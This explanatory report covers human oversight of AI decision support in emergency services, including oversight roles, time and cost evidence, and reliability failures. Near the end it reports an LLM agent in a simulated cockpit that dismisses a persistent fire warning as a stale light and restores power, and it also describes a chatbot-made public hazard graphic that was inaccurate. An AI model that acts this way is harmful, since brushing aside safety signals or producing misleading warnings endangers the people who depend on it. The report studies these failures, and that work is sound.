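# Human oversight of AI decision support in emergency management

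## What does AI do in an emergency, and what does it mean to keep a human in the loop?

Emergency management is the work of preparing for, responding to and recovering from fires, floods, earthquakes, epidemics, industrial accidents and similar events. Fire and ambulance services, police forces, weather services and civil protection agencies do most of this work, and they increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of it. They usually use AI for decision support, in which software gathers information, analyses it or makes recommendations, and a person decides.

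SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review that European science academies prepared for the European Commission, describes a range of uses. AI forecasts floods and wildfires, finds damaged buildings in satellite and drone images, sorts social media posts, plans evacuation routes and answers questions from the public. Large language models (LLMs), which are AI models trained on text to write, summarise and answer questions, draft situation reports. SAPEA considers satellite image analysis and weather forecasting established, and AI agents that help make decisions experimental. The review excludes software that only follows fixed if-then rules, although many alarms in emergency services work that way and raise the same questions about supervision.

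The common answer to worries about such tools is to keep "a human in the loop", but the phrase does not specify which human, or at what point in the decision.

### Who decides

Titles and legal powers differ from country to country, but five roles recur.

The call handler answers the emergency line and decides, often within a minute or two, what kind of incident this is, how urgent it is and whom to send. The only evidence may be the voice of a frightened caller who can see only part of what is happening. The incident commander, the officer in charge of the response at the scene, decides where crews go, whether they attack a fire or pull back, where the cordon runs and when to call for more help. The emergency operations centre coordinates agencies and resources from a location away from the scene. Its staff can see more of the region than the commander can, but less of the fire. They decide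 which hospital takes the casualties, which neighbouring district lends fire engines and where evacuees will sleep.

The warning authority is the body with the power to alert the public, such as a weather service for a storm, or the police or a civil protection agency for a gas cloud. Its duty officer decides whether to warn, which streets to include and which protective action to tell people to take. A protective action is a measure to shield the public, such as evacuation or sheltering indoors. The elected official (a mayor, governor or minister) makes the decisions that need political authority, such as declaring a state of emergency or closing the schools, and answers for them in public. In a small town, one person may hold two of these roles.

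A tool that suits one of these people can be useless to another. A call handler needs a suggestion while the caller is still on the line. A mayor may have an hour to decide, and needs reasons they can defend at a press conference.

### Four stages of a decision

Engineers once ranked automation on a single scale, from a person doing everything to a computer acting without telling anyone. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. They split a decision into four stages that a designer can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They also warned that automation changes the work people do, as well as replacing some of it.

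Emergency tools exist for every stage. At the first, AI can coordinate a swarm of drones that searches an area and adjusts its pattern as conditions change. For analysis, a platform called AIDR sorts Twitter posts during disasters. *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025) describes how people label a small sample of posts, the model learns from the labels and classifies the rest, and people then label more to improve it. After an earthquake in Pakistan, AIDR reached an AUC of 80%, which means it had an 80% chance of ranking a randomly chosen relevant post above a randomly chosen irrelevant one. Random guessing would score 50%.

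DisasterResponseGPT belongs to the third stage, choosing. It uses an LLM that has been given disaster response guidelines to draft several plans of action within seconds, which a person then validates. At the fourth stage, software can translate a warning into local languages and send it by text message, radio and social media. These examples show where a tool would be used in a decision, but they are weak evidence of what emergency services run every day, since much of what Domfeh and Dancy found across 51 studies is research software.

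Splitting the decision this way shows that a system can be almost fully automatic at one stage and manual at the next, in which case it doesn't help to ask whether the system as a whole is automated. For example, analysis is automatic when a model sorts a hundred thousand posts that nobody has read, but choice is still manual if a duty officer then reads the top fifty and decides, by judgement alone, where to send the boats. A public warning can work the other way round, with the officer weighing the evidence and deciding unaided before software translates and transmits the message in seconds.

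The stages also affect one another. The officer in charge of the boats keeps full authority over where they go, but she will never see a plea for help that the model mistakenly ranked ninety-thousandth. The error in analysis has narrowed her choice in a way she cannot detect.

SAPEA objects that all stage models assume one operator in a stable setting. In an emergency, many people work with many machines at once, and roles shift. Giving the software more work at one point can then leave people with a poorer grasp of the situation and disrupt their coordination, unless the designers have planned for how the tasks depend on each other. For example, an analyst may assume that the drone operator checked the images, while the commander assumes that the analyst did. The four stages are still a good way to identify where a tool fits, but they don't specify who should monitor it.

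### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. For example, software might monitor an emergency call and propose "cardiac arrest, highest priority", but no ambulance leaves until the call handler confirms.

With a human on the loop, the system acts within set limits while a person watches and can intervene. For example, search drones can choose their own flight paths inside a marked area while a pilot monitors them and can recall them. This arrangement depends on the pilot noticing that something has gone wrong, which is a different skill from flying.

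When a human is out of the loop, the system acts without routine supervision, though people can normally still switch it off. Earthquake early warning comes close to this. Instruments near the epicentre detect the first, weaker waves, and software alerts places that the strong shaking has not yet reached. The shaking may arrive a few seconds after the alert, which is too soon for anyone to review the message before it goes out. Many of these systems use conventional seismology and no AI, but the human role is the same.

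The three labels describe who has to act before the machine does, but reveal little about how much control people have. According to SAPEA, which draws on research into "meaningful human control", an approval step preserves a person's authority only if that person can understand and question the advice.

An evacuation tool might show a duty officer a map with four streets shaded and a button marked "approve". She can approve with one press, but to refuse she would have to know what the shading is based on, such as a wind reading from an airport twenty kilometres away, and have a few minutes to check it. She would also need an alternative plan. Without these, refusing means doing nothing while the hazard grows, so she will probably approve whatever appears. The log will show a human in the loop for every decision. European law requires human oversight of some emergency systems, which raises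 the question of whether this kind of approval should count.

SAPEA found research on suitable levels of human control for weapons, automated vehicles and health care, but none that establishes which level suits which task in crisis management. It also observed that crisis tools are not consistently designed to keep a person in the loop, or tested under stress with one there. Stress matters because people who decide quickly and in danger do not reason the way most software designers expect.

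### How experienced commanders decide

*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) found little evidence that American fire officers used the textbook method of listing options, scoring each against several criteria and choosing the best. The researchers interviewed 26 officers, who averaged 23 years' service, about difficult incidents, mostly fires, and identified 156 points at which the officer could have acted differently. At over 80% of these points, the officer recognised the situation as typical of a kind he knew, which brought a typical response to mind. Fewer than 12% showed any sign that the officer had compared two or more options side by side. About 78% of the decisions took less than a minute. Many officers did not think they had decided anything, and the interviewers sometimes had to suggest the alternatives.

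Klein and colleagues built the recognition-primed decision model from these accounts. The commander matches cues such as the colour of the smoke, the layout of the building and the people at risk to a pattern from past fires. The pattern gives him expectations about what will happen next and a first course of action. If there is time to question that action, he imagines carrying it out. If he expects it to work, he gives the order. Otherwise he modifies or drops it, and only then considers another.

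One rescue shows the process step by step. A semi-conscious woman hung from the metal supports of a sign at a highway overpass, and two firefighters were holding on to her. The commander first thought of the standard rescue harness, but it fastens from the front and she was face down. He rejected it after picturing two ways to use it, because he saw that turning her over would endanger her and his crew, and judged that fastening it from behind would strain her back. A second standard device, a rescue strap, had the same problem. He tried to think of a new way to use the strap but found nothing simple enough to talk his crew through. Then he remembered the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which have one buckle and attach easily from behind, and he called for one. All this took under a minute, and he never compared two options with each other.

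The belt was sized for a firefighter in a heavy coat, so the woman slipped through it, and a crew on a ladder below caught her. The commander realised afterwards that a plain rope would have been better, but he hadn't thought of it at the time. Commanders who decide by recognition find a workable action quickly, but not necessarily the best one.

The same skill also lets people notice that something is wrong. Another officer in the study led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the heart of the fire. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house was getting very hot but was oddly quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the real fire was in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues thought he had reacted because the cues didn't fit any pattern he knew. Human oversight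 relies on reactions like this one, but a person looking at a screen in an operations centre can't feel the heat or notice the quiet.

The officers in the study reconstructed their thinking from memory, in some cases years later, and the researchers inferred much of the rest without formally checking that different coders would agree. The researchers studied how officers made decisions without assessing the results, and some of the decisions were mistakes. Nearly forty years later, Kern, Hüttenbrenner and colleagues (2026) still start from the model in *Decision-Making in Emergency Response Organisations*, but they identify unfamiliar hazards as its weakness.

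Klein and colleagues also found this weakness. In one of their cases, a fire at an oil pumping station burned for almost a week. The local officers had never seen anything like it, so instead of quickly recognising what to do, they consulted at length in groups and eventually turned to outside experts. A hazard that only looks familiar is more dangerous, because nobody stops to consult. In 2013, firefighters in West, Texas, came to a burning fertiliser facility. It looked like a building fire, so they fought it as one. Ammonium nitrate stored there exploded and killed several of them. Kern and colleagues are inconsistent about how much the crews knew about the ammonium nitrate, but they say the crews did not foresee how quickly the fire could turn into an explosion.

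Decision support ought to help most in cases like these, but it is little used at the scene. Kern and colleagues say this is because many tools are designed for a commander who collects data and compares alternatives, and give large amounts of raw information to someone who has no attention to spare. A single suggestion that the commander can picture and test would fit better with how commanders think. But it would also replace the commander's own first idea, so its quality would matter much more.

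Oversight is harder when a commander lacks experience, which is also when she most needs advice. A commander who has been to hundreds of house fires will spot bad advice about them, and needs little advice anyway. She needs it badly when she faces a substance she has met only in training, but she is then poorly placed to see that it is wrong. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) incidents put most commanders in that position.

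### A chlorine leak at night

Suppose a freight train derails beside a town shortly after two in the morning, and a tank car begins to leak chlorine. Chlorine is a toxic gas that attacks the eyes and lungs. It is heavier than air, so it collects in low ground, which here includes a row of houses and a care home. The call handler has three callers who report a smell like bleach and one who can't stop coughing. The first incident commander arrives from upwind and sees a pale cloud in her headlights, but she can't tell how big the hole is. She therefore lacks the source term, which describes what was released, how much, where, when and for how long. The emergency operations centre can run a dispersion model to calculate where the gas will travel and at what concentration, but the model needs the source term and a wind reading, and the wind is light and shifting. Most of the town is asleep, and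 the warning authority has to choose between telling people to leave, which may send them into the gas, and telling them to shut their windows and stay, which may fail if the leak goes on for hours. The mayor wants to know whether to order the whole town out. Software could help all of them, and how to divide the work between people and software depends on what each can still check at that hour.

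## How much time and money does AI save?

Recent reviews of AI in emergency management report very few measured savings. They cover what the tools do, how many are on sale and what emergency managers hope for, but they seldom compare how long a job took before the software with how long it takes now.

The AIDE Initiative's *AI for Disasters and Emergencies* (August 2026), an American report, is based on two studies. *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, catalogues 1,179 AI products without testing any of them. *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026), written for the policy programme Aspen Digital, uses workshops and interviews with 49 people from 37 organisations to describe what emergency managers need and what stops them from using AI.

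Greenberg and Anderson describe two savings that participants reported. One official used an LLM to prepare a disaster declaration request, by which a US state asks for federal aid, in hours instead of several days. A jurisdiction used an LLM on a document-heavy administrative process and cut its spending on contract support by more than 90%. Greenberg and Anderson don't name the official or the jurisdiction, or explain how the savings were measured.

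Both claims are plausible, but neither is enough to base a budget on. The 90% saving is reported without the size of the original contract, so it might pay for another planner or might not even cover the training. It also counts only payments to contractors, so work that moved to the jurisdiction's own staff would look like a saving. A state that submits its declaration request three days earlier may get its aid three days sooner, or no sooner if the request then waits in a queue for federal review.

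### What to measure, task by task

Neither study compared how long AI and people take to map damage, detect wildfires, make forecasts, handle calls or draft messages. Any figure for the time saved on these tasks depends on when timing starts and what the AI replaced.

An AI model may mark collapsed buildings in satellite images in minutes where analysts need hours, but both need an image first, and the satellite may not pass over for some time or cloud may block its view. If the image arrives five hours after an earthquake and analysts need three more hours to map the damage, they finish the map after eight hours. A model that maps the damage in ten minutes cuts the analysis time by 94%, but it cuts the total wait by only 35%, to five hours and ten minutes. A vendor will quote the 94% figure, but a fair test would also measure the total wait. It would give the analysts and the model the same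 images and compare both maps with a survey on the ground, since a fast map that misses a collapsed school may lose more time than it saves.

The time a wildfire camera saves depends on how soon someone would otherwise have reported the fire. If the software flags smoke at 14:02 and a driver phones it in at 14:05, the camera has saved three minutes. It saves more when it detects a remote fire at three in the morning that might have gone unreported until dawn, and an agency will be tempted to publish that case. The median time saved across all fires is more useful, provided it includes fires that someone phoned in before the camera detected them.

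"Faster" forecasting can mean that a model finishes its calculation sooner or that it predicts further ahead with the same accuracy. If a run takes one minute instead of an hour, a town gains at most 59 minutes of warning. Better accuracy further ahead could give it another day, if the duty officer is willing to act on a forecast that early. Forecasts are at least easy to score, because anyone can compare them with the weather that followed. But SAPEA warns that a flood system that works in one river basin may fail in another, where the hydrology, sensors or historical records differ. A gain in warning time on one river is therefore weak evidence of a gain on another. For similar reasons, SAPEA declined to give AI tools general maturity scores.

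Software that answers non-emergency calls, such as those about noise or a blocked road, saves call handlers some time. On a quiet night, this doesn't shorten the wait for emergency callers because handlers are already free. In a storm, when every line is busy, it might shorten the wait a lot. The change in emergency callers' waits at the busiest hours is a more useful measure than the number of calls the software answers, though that number is easy to publish. An evaluation should also count the emergencies that the software treated as routine, such as a call to the non-emergency number from a man who says his wife "seems a bit confused" when she is having a stroke.

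Some emergency managers already use LLMs for first drafts. Jensen and colleagues think that automatic notes, drafts and summaries could save substantial time when a major incident stretches the staff, but they give no figure. Any estimate has to subtract the time spent checking. Suppose a duty officer takes an hour to write a situation report. If the LLM writes a draft in two minutes and she needs 25 minutes to check it against the logs, she saves 33 minutes. She would save less on a public warning, because she should check every line in case an error sends people the wrong way.

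### Why a faster map may not bring help sooner

All these figures measure time saved on a task. People waiting for help care about when it arrives, and the two can differ greatly.

Suppose that after an earthquake, rescue crews can't leave until they have a map of the damage and a clear road. Analysts need 12 hours to make the map. Bulldozers need 10 hours to clear the road, and both jobs start at the same time. The crews leave when the slower job is done, at hour 12.

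Now an AI system makes the map in 20 minutes, which saves 11 hours and 40 minutes. The road still takes 10 hours, so the crews leave at hour 10, 2 hours earlier than before. The other 9 hours and 40 minutes free the analysts for other work but don't get help to anyone sooner.

Put as a formula, the crews leave at

departure = max(mapping time + checking time, road time)

where "max" means the larger of the two. With the AI map, this is the larger of 20 minutes plus checking, and 10 hours. An hour of checking by a person makes the map ready at 1 hour 20, and the crews still leave at hour 10. In fact people could spend 9 hours and 40 minutes on the map before they delayed anyone. An agency that skips the check "to save time" would accept the risk of a wrong map and gain nothing.

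This depends on the two jobs running in parallel. If the bulldozer drivers need the map to know which road to clear, the two times add together. The crews then leave after 12 + 10 = 22 hours without AI and after 10 hours and 20 minutes with it, so help reaches the people under the rubble 11 hours and 40 minutes sooner. In that case, each hour spent checking the map delays the crews by an hour. Real operations usually fall between these two cases. For example, a rough map may be enough to send the bulldozers out while a person checks the details that the rescue crews will need later.

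Estimating what a tool saves requires knowing what else responders are waiting for, and whether that work depends on the tool's output. This differs between incidents and can change during one. For example, crews may be delayed first by a blocked road and then, once it is open, by a shortage of ambulances.

### What is on sale, and what emergency managers need

Jensen and colleagues searched the market between October 2025 and March 2026 and found 1,179 products from 717 companies. Of these, 53% support disaster response, 36% recovery and 12% preparedness. More than 40% are general software not designed for emergencies. The researchers divided emergency management into 45 areas of work and found at least nine products for each, but most products cover only a narrow part of an area.

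Clearing debris and opening routes, which held up the crews in the example, is among the areas with the fewest products. This may matter little because software can't move rubble, though it might help decide which road to clear first. In search and rescue, many products find people in drone video or steer a drone without satellite navigation, but few help with the step between pulling someone out and medical triage, so AI can shorten the search while the injured still wait at the next stage.

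Emergency managers in jurisdictions of every size told Greenberg and Anderson that situational awareness, or knowing what is happening and what matters, is their hardest task. Staff watch several platforms, pick out the important information and copy it by hand from one system to another. "We're still hand jamming that information and it's 2026," said one county official.

More products serve situational awareness than any other purpose, but Jensen and colleagues found that most of them deliver a single kind of feed, such as weather, satellite images or social media. An emergency manager who buys four of these still has to combine the feeds herself, which was already the slow part. Only a few tools connect the others.

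Participants in Greenberg and Anderson's workshops named 40 possible uses of AI. They valued help with situational awareness most, and mentioned planning about half as often. Many also wanted relief from grants, budgets and email. One man, the only emergency manager in his jurisdiction, uses an LLM at night to research the plans he works on by day. Emergency managers spend most of their time on preparedness, according to Jensen and colleagues, so a large share of the possible savings may lie in office work between emergencies. Both savings that participants reported were in paperwork. Those hours are valuable, but saving them would lead to better plans and more frequent exercises rather than a faster emergency response.

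Jensen and colleagues used LLMs and web searches to find the products, which favours companies that advertise their AI well. They also relied almost entirely on public information, much of it from the companies. Nearly three quarters of the products are documented as deployed at several sites or in several countries, but the researchers caution that this doesn't show how well a product works.

### The costs that a headline saving leaves out

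A saving of "days to hours" covers the hours when the tool is running. An agency pays for much else before and after.

Agencies have to prepare their data before they can use AI. Barr, Lesperance and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research*, a report from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory for the US Department of Homeland Security, found that poor handling and sharing of data already hampers emergency management before AI is introduced. Individual systems leave gaps in what agencies can share with each other. If one county records a closed road as a point on a map and its neighbour records it as a line in a spreadsheet, someone has to reconcile the two before a model can use them, and keep doing so as the records change.

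Then the product has to connect to the systems the agency already has. Jensen and colleagues found that 62% of products need technical integration, which takes programmers or outside contractors, while only 15% work straight away. About one in five is an add-on that only works with another product, and its advertising may not make this obvious. After setup, staff have to keep entering data into 44% of all the products in the catalogue, including many incident and dispatch systems, even during a disaster, when staff have the least time.

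Prices are even harder to find. Jensen and colleagues searched company websites, online marketplaces, federal purchasing records and city council documents, but didn't consider the results good enough to report any cost figures. A small office is unlikely to find better price information before it buys.

Staff need training, and so do their replacements. Someone with experience also has to check the output. One jurisdiction in the study by Greenberg and Anderson has an experienced planner validate an LLM's assessment of its plans. Other participants worried that junior staff wouldn't catch the errors. AI therefore saves junior staff's time, but checking its output takes senior staff's time, which is scarcer and more expensive.

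False alarms also take time. If a network of wildfire cameras produces 60 false alarms a day and a person needs two minutes to dismiss each, that is two hours of work every day, even when there is no fire. If nobody dismisses them and a fire engine responds to one, that engine isn't available for a real fire elsewhere.

The last cost is maintaining the ability to work when the software fails. Jensen and colleagues found that 78% of products need a continuous internet connection and only 10% can work fully offline. Storms and earthquakes cut connections. The company's servers may also go down, and 68% of the companies don't advertise 24-hour technical help. If staff forget how to map damage or take calls without the software, the agency won't be able to do that work when the software fails in an emergency. An agency that keeps its staff in practice still pays for part of the capacity that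 the AI was supposed to replace.

Small offices take longest to recover the time spent on integration and training. Suppose that this work takes 200 staff hours and the tool saves 33 minutes on each situation report, as in the earlier example. The agency recovers those hours after about 364 reports. A large operations centre that writes ten a day reaches that number in five or six weeks. An office that writes two a week needs three and a half years, and by then it may have changed products. This calculation leaves out the price of the licence.

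### Opportunity cost

Even a tool that pays for itself may be a poor purchase if something else would have helped more. In December 2025, the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, which advises the European Commission, issued the statement *Framing the risks and opportunities of AI uses in crisis management* (Ellemers, Izdebski and colleagues, 2025). The statement, which accompanies a review by SAPEA, recommends that authorities systematically consider the opportunity cost of any use of AI, which is the value of the best thing an agency could have done instead with the same money and staff.

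The advice makes sense because agencies tend to compare a new tool with doing nothing, which makes almost any tool look good. Buying a tool on trust is also harder to justify when its dangers are unclear. The Commission's crisis centre had asked for the advice because no one had yet done an EU-wide assessment of the risks of AI in crisis management.

In the earthquake example, how much AI saves depends on what it is compared with. Suppose the town could also bring in extra analysts, who would finish the map in 10 hours, or rent more bulldozers, which would clear the road in 6 hours.

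| What the town pays for | Map ready | Road clear | Crews leave | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 12 h | 10 h | 12 h | none |
| AI map with an hour of checking | 1 h 20 min | 10 h | 10 h | 2 h |
| Extra analysts | 10 h | 10 h | 10 h | 2 h |
| More bulldozers | 12 h | 6 h | 12 h | none |
| AI map with checking, and more bulldozers | 1 h 20 min | 6 h | 6 h | 6 h |

On its own, the AI map gets the crews out no earlier than the extra analysts do. If analysts from a neighbouring region would come for free, the town might do better to spend its money elsewhere. But bulldozers alone save no time, because the crews would still be waiting for the map, while bulldozers and the AI together save 6 hours. Opportunity cost can therefore count for or against AI, and the buyer has to look at the whole operation to assess it.

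Adopting software also takes staff time away from other work. Greenberg and Anderson point out that more than half of local emergency management agencies in the United States have one full-time employee or none. If an agency's only full-time employee spends a month choosing and setting up software, she can't run the evacuation exercise she had planned for that month.

Two more recommendations published with SAPEA's review affect cost. One is an inventory of AI tools that agencies in the EU's member states may already use, which could stop a country from paying for something its own weather service has. The other is to train crisis staff on tools both with and without AI. This costs more, but it provides the fallback capacity that most products in the American catalogue would require.

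### Who has adopted AI so far

Jensen and colleagues base their account of AI adoption on a 2025 survey by Argonne National Laboratory. Of the eight technologies in the survey, AI was the least accessible to emergency management offices. Offices that serve more than 500,000 people were over twice as likely to have it as those that serve fewer than 50,000, and 39% of the smaller group said they could not get it. State offices could share their AI, but only 3% provide it to local or tribal offices. The survey is more than a year old, and access may have grown since. It also measures only whether offices can get AI, not how well they use it.

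In a separate survey of state agencies, 79% wanted AI or machine learning that they weren't yet using, so lack of interest doesn't explain the low numbers. The main obstacles were money and staff expertise. Local offices often said they also found it hard to justify the return on investment, understandably, since they have only two anecdotes and hardly any published prices to go on.

Greenberg and Anderson heard from emergency managers who use LLMs through personal accounts instead of waiting for their agency to buy a tool. These managers enter only public information because they don't fully understand how the provider stores what they enter. This use adds almost nothing to the agency's recorded costs, but the agency also has no record of how much time the LLMs save or how often somebody has to correct them.

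In 2007 the US National Research Council called for an independent body to evaluate technology for disaster managers, much as consumer magazines test household products. Jensen and colleagues found no similarly prominent body for AI products in emergency management and propose one. They also call for research on whether LLMs can support emergency management tasks effectively. The Markle Foundation (2026), which leads the AIDE Initiative, lists pilots and research among its next steps. A pilot could supply the missing figures if the agency measures how long tasks take before it starts using the software.

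## What can today's AI not be relied on to do in a crisis?

Published accuracy figures are a weak guide to how reliable an AI tool will be in a crisis, because researchers usually test a model on data much like its training data, and an emergency may look quite different. The most important causes of failure in emergencies are distribution shift, poor calibration, invented or outdated facts, and missing local knowledge. Sensor false alarms are a separate problem, since they affect simple detectors as well as AI.

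### Distribution shift

A model that grades building damage learns which pixel patterns went with which grade in its training images, and it applies those patterns to every new image, whether or not they fit. Suppose it was trained on images of timber houses that lost their roofs in hurricanes. When an earthquake crushes the lower floors of a concrete building, the roof may come down in one piece and look sound from above, so the model grades the building as undamaged. Engineers call this mismatch between training data and new images distribution shift.

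The data behind many damage models makes such errors likely. xBD, the largest fully annotated set of satellite images for damage assessment, covers 19 disasters and about 850,000 buildings. *Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management* (D'cruz, Zolotas and colleagues, 2025) points out that most of its images show the United States and the western Pacific. Models trained on xBD rarely work as well in regions it under-represents, or on radar images, which satellites can take through cloud. Categories that are rare within a dataset cause similar problems. On RescueNet, a set of drone images from Hurricane Michael, a standard model does well overall but fails on blocked roads, the category that matters most to rescue crews about to set out.

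Crises are rare, so there is little data to train models on. SAPEA adds that climate change alters the patterns models have learned, and that the response to a crisis can alter them too. For example, once a town evacuates, phone records stop showing where its residents live. SAPEA recommends building physical knowledge into the models and combining AI forecasts with conventional ones, which often work better for events unlike any in the past.

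The problem is less severe in some areas, and SAPEA cites progress in forecasting rare, extreme tropical cyclones. But *Emergency Response Automation (ERA) as a Safety-Critical System* (Liu, Chu and Feng, 2026) reviewed 198 studies and found that distribution shift and too little validation of decision-making software were among the persistent problems.

### Poor calibration

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the buildings it marks as collapsed with 90% confidence, about 90% should have collapsed. If only 60% have, crews who trust the stated confidence will search 40 sound buildings in every 100, instead of the 10 they expected.

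A model's confidence score comes from the same learned patterns as its answer, and ordinary training does little to lower the score when the input is unfamiliar. SAPEA warns that current models tend to be overconfident, especially when they are wrong because the input differs from their training data (distribution shift). Users most need a reliable score in those cases.

A model's overall accuracy can be a poor guide to how well it handles the cases that matter most. D'cruz and colleagues trained a model to sort social media posts from disasters into four categories, and it got 81% of them right. One category was for people affected by the disaster, including the injured, dead and missing. Only 47% of the posts the model put in that category belonged there, and it found only 51% of the posts that did belong. A duty officer who took 81% as the chance that any given label was right would trust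 the model far too much on these posts.

An agency can check a model's calibration by recording its scores and comparing them with what happened, but this takes many cases. A model that sorts emergency calls can be checked within weeks. For a hazard that strikes once in twenty years, the agency may never record enough real events to check the model.

### Invented and outdated facts

An LLM produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next, so it can make up a phone number that looks as convincing as a real one. Researchers call such fabrications hallucinations, and SAPEA notes that some expect LLMs will always produce them. LLMs can also give outdated facts, because their training data ends at some date and a model that searches the web may retrieve last week's flood alert as easily as today's.

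Grist, an American news outlet, reported in October 2026 that a county emergency manager had published an inaccurate chatbot-made graphic about Hurricane Isaias, showing where a "sting jet" of high winds might threaten the Alabama coast. Laura Myers, who directs the University of Alabama's Center for Advanced Public Safety, heard about it from a meteorologist. The manager had wanted people to focus on the risk to his county, and Myers said the graphic "did what he wanted it to do, but it was not meteorologically accurate."

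The story is second-hand, and Grist doesn't name the chatbot, explain what was wrong with the graphic or say whether anyone acted on it. But it shows how the error got through. The chatbot gave the manager the attention-getting picture he had asked for, and he would have needed a meteorologist's knowledge to see the mistake. The public had even less reason to doubt a graphic from the county.

People at risk also ask chatbots directly. Hezron Ochiel, a Kenyan communication researcher, described in the Mail & Guardian testing the flood advice chatbots give families in Kenya, Mozambique, Ghana, Malawi, Nigeria and Tanzania. His scenarios included water entering a house at night, conflicting evacuation messages and a phone running out of battery. Most of the 36 responses gave useful general advice, such as moving children away from the water and seeking higher ground.

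The chatbots' answers were weaker on whether there was a warning for the user's own area. Readers could mistake the seasonal forecasts or old alerts in some answers for current warnings, and some answers gave emergency contacts without enough verification. In the best answers, the chatbots said they could not confirm a warning and referred the user to an official source. Ochiel calls the study small and exploratory. He tested the chatbots unevenly and gives no count of errors, so his results show what kinds of mistake to look for but not how often they occur.

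### Missing local knowledge

Much of what responders know about a place, such as which underpass floods first or which pastor people will listen to, is not in any dataset. A model that lacks a local fact may substitute what is usual elsewhere.

A safer way for AI to handle missing information is to leave blanks, as it did with an alert about flooding on the San Juan River in New Mexico. The county had told people to evacuate without identifying itself or specifying who should leave. At Grist's request, a disaster researcher ran the alert through software from EM1, a company that makes AI for emergency managers. The new version named the county and included a warning not to walk or drive through floodwater. It had blanks for the location, the evacuation area and the official source of updates, because the original didn't contain them.

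Someone who knows the county still has to fill in those blanks and notice what the software removed. The original listed a park as open to people, pets and RVs. The new version left out the RVs, which could matter to a family that lives in one.

Sometimes more data would not supply the missing knowledge. SAPEA describes a comparison of two methods for ranking the social vulnerability of communes in Burkina Faso. One method combines indicators according to theory, and the other derives the relationships statistically from the data. Both used the same datasets, but many of the communes ranked most vulnerable by one method were ranked least vulnerable by the other. There is no direct measurement of vulnerability to show which ranking is right, so an agency that uses either one to decide where to send aid needs people who know the communes to question it.

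### Has AI outperformed people with disaster experience?

D'cruz and colleagues report that their autonomous system made the right decision 88% of the time, compared with 63.34% for people who had experienced disasters. The system's accuracy was 24.66 percentage points higher, a relative difference of 38.93%.

The "decisions" were labels for posts and images from existing datasets. Each scenario had up to five steps:

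1. Is this social media post informative about the disaster?
2. Which kind of humanitarian information does it contain?
3. How severe is the damage in the post?
4. How severe is the damage in this satellite image?
5. How severe is the damage in this drone image?

At each step, the system or the person picked an answer from a short list or asked for more data. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong one lost five, and a request for data lost one. Each request brought up a different post or image, whereas a real commander would want more information about the same building.

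The 61 participants were 12 stakeholders involved in rescue or relief, 19 disaster victims and 30 volunteers. The researchers recruited them through social media and personal contacts. After a short tutorial, participants answered in a web application without AI help, while the system's decision-making software received confidence scores from models trained on the same datasets. Always picking the highest-scoring answer was right 82% of the time, so most of the system's lead over people came from those models.

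The models had also learned how each dataset labels damage, which was an advantage because the labels were inconsistent. The researchers had merged some damage grades to simplify the training, so a house with minor damage counted as "major damage" in a satellite image but as "no damage" in a drone image. A participant who judged both images sensibly could therefore lose points.

Stakeholders were right 65.2% of the time and victims 65.8%. If the test measured skill at managing disasters, the stakeholders should have done better than the victims. D'cruz and colleagues suggest that disaster fatigue explains why the stakeholder who completed the most scenarios scored only 58.9%, but boredom after 18 rounds of an online quiz could also explain it.

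The study's other main claim is that the system's accuracy was 60.94% more stable than that of the rule that always picks the highest score. This appears to compare two different things. When each answer is simply right or wrong, the standard deviation depends only on the accuracy, *p*:

standard deviation = √(*p*(1 − *p*))

For the rule's accuracy of 82.01%, this gives 0.384, which matches the reported figure. For the system's 88%, it gives 0.325, but the study reports 0.15, probably because that figure describes averages of several answers, which vary less than single answers. If both figures described single answers, the improvement would be about 15%.

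The scores also conflict. The study reports that 1,736 of 1,809 scenarios earned the full five points but gives an average of 1.4. Even if all the others had scored minus five, the average would be about 4.6.

At most, the study shows that software can label familiar kinds of posts and images more accurately than people working alone with little practice. That could be useful for sorting posts or making a first damage map. The study doesn't show how well people would do with the software's help, or how well the software would do in a disaster outside the datasets.

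The test shows almost nothing about commanding a response. A commander has to decide which crews to send, what to tell other agencies and when to pull out. The officer who rescued the woman from the highway sign succeeded because he thought of a ladder belt, which wasn't among the standard options. The test allowed only answers from a list. D'cruz and colleagues themselves consider legal and ethical checks, and safety mechanisms for irreversible decisions, essential before practical use.

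### LLM agents in an aircraft emergency

Carrying out an emergency procedure is closer to an operational task than labelling images is. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 LLM agents, which are LLMs that can operate connected tools, in a simulated cockpit. The agents read instruments and set switches while a notional captain flew the aircraft. The 73 tasks covered emergencies such as engine failures and fires in two light aircraft, and each agent attempted every task three times. A run counted as a success only if the agent reached every goal in the procedure and broke no safety rule.

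Success rates ranged from 12.3% to 72.6%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest. About two thirds of all failed runs achieved the critical outcomes but left something else undone. GPT-5.6 Sol broke a safety rule in fewer than 3% of its runs.

It succeeded in all three attempts on 53.4% of the tasks. If every attempt had been equally likely to fail, the figure would have been about 38% (0.726 × 0.726 × 0.726), so it was dependable on some tasks and poor on others. On the twin-engine aircraft, it succeeded in 97% of runs that involved shutting down a failed engine in flight but only 8% of those with an engine fire, a difference that a pilot could not learn from the 73% average.

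Some errors came from general knowledge that sounded reasonable but was wrong for the aircraft. The twin-engine aircraft's handbook says to open the cowl flap, which lets air flow through the engine compartment, if an engine catches fire. Yuan and colleagues examined the written reasoning of four models and found that, in 29 failed runs, three of them had closed the flap to starve the fire of air.

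DeepSeek V4 Pro's handling of an electrical fire in the single-engine aircraft was more worrying. The model left the standby battery connected, so the fire kept burning. The warning stayed on through five checks, but the model treated it as a light that "might just stay lit until we reset things". It then opened the vents and switched the power back on.

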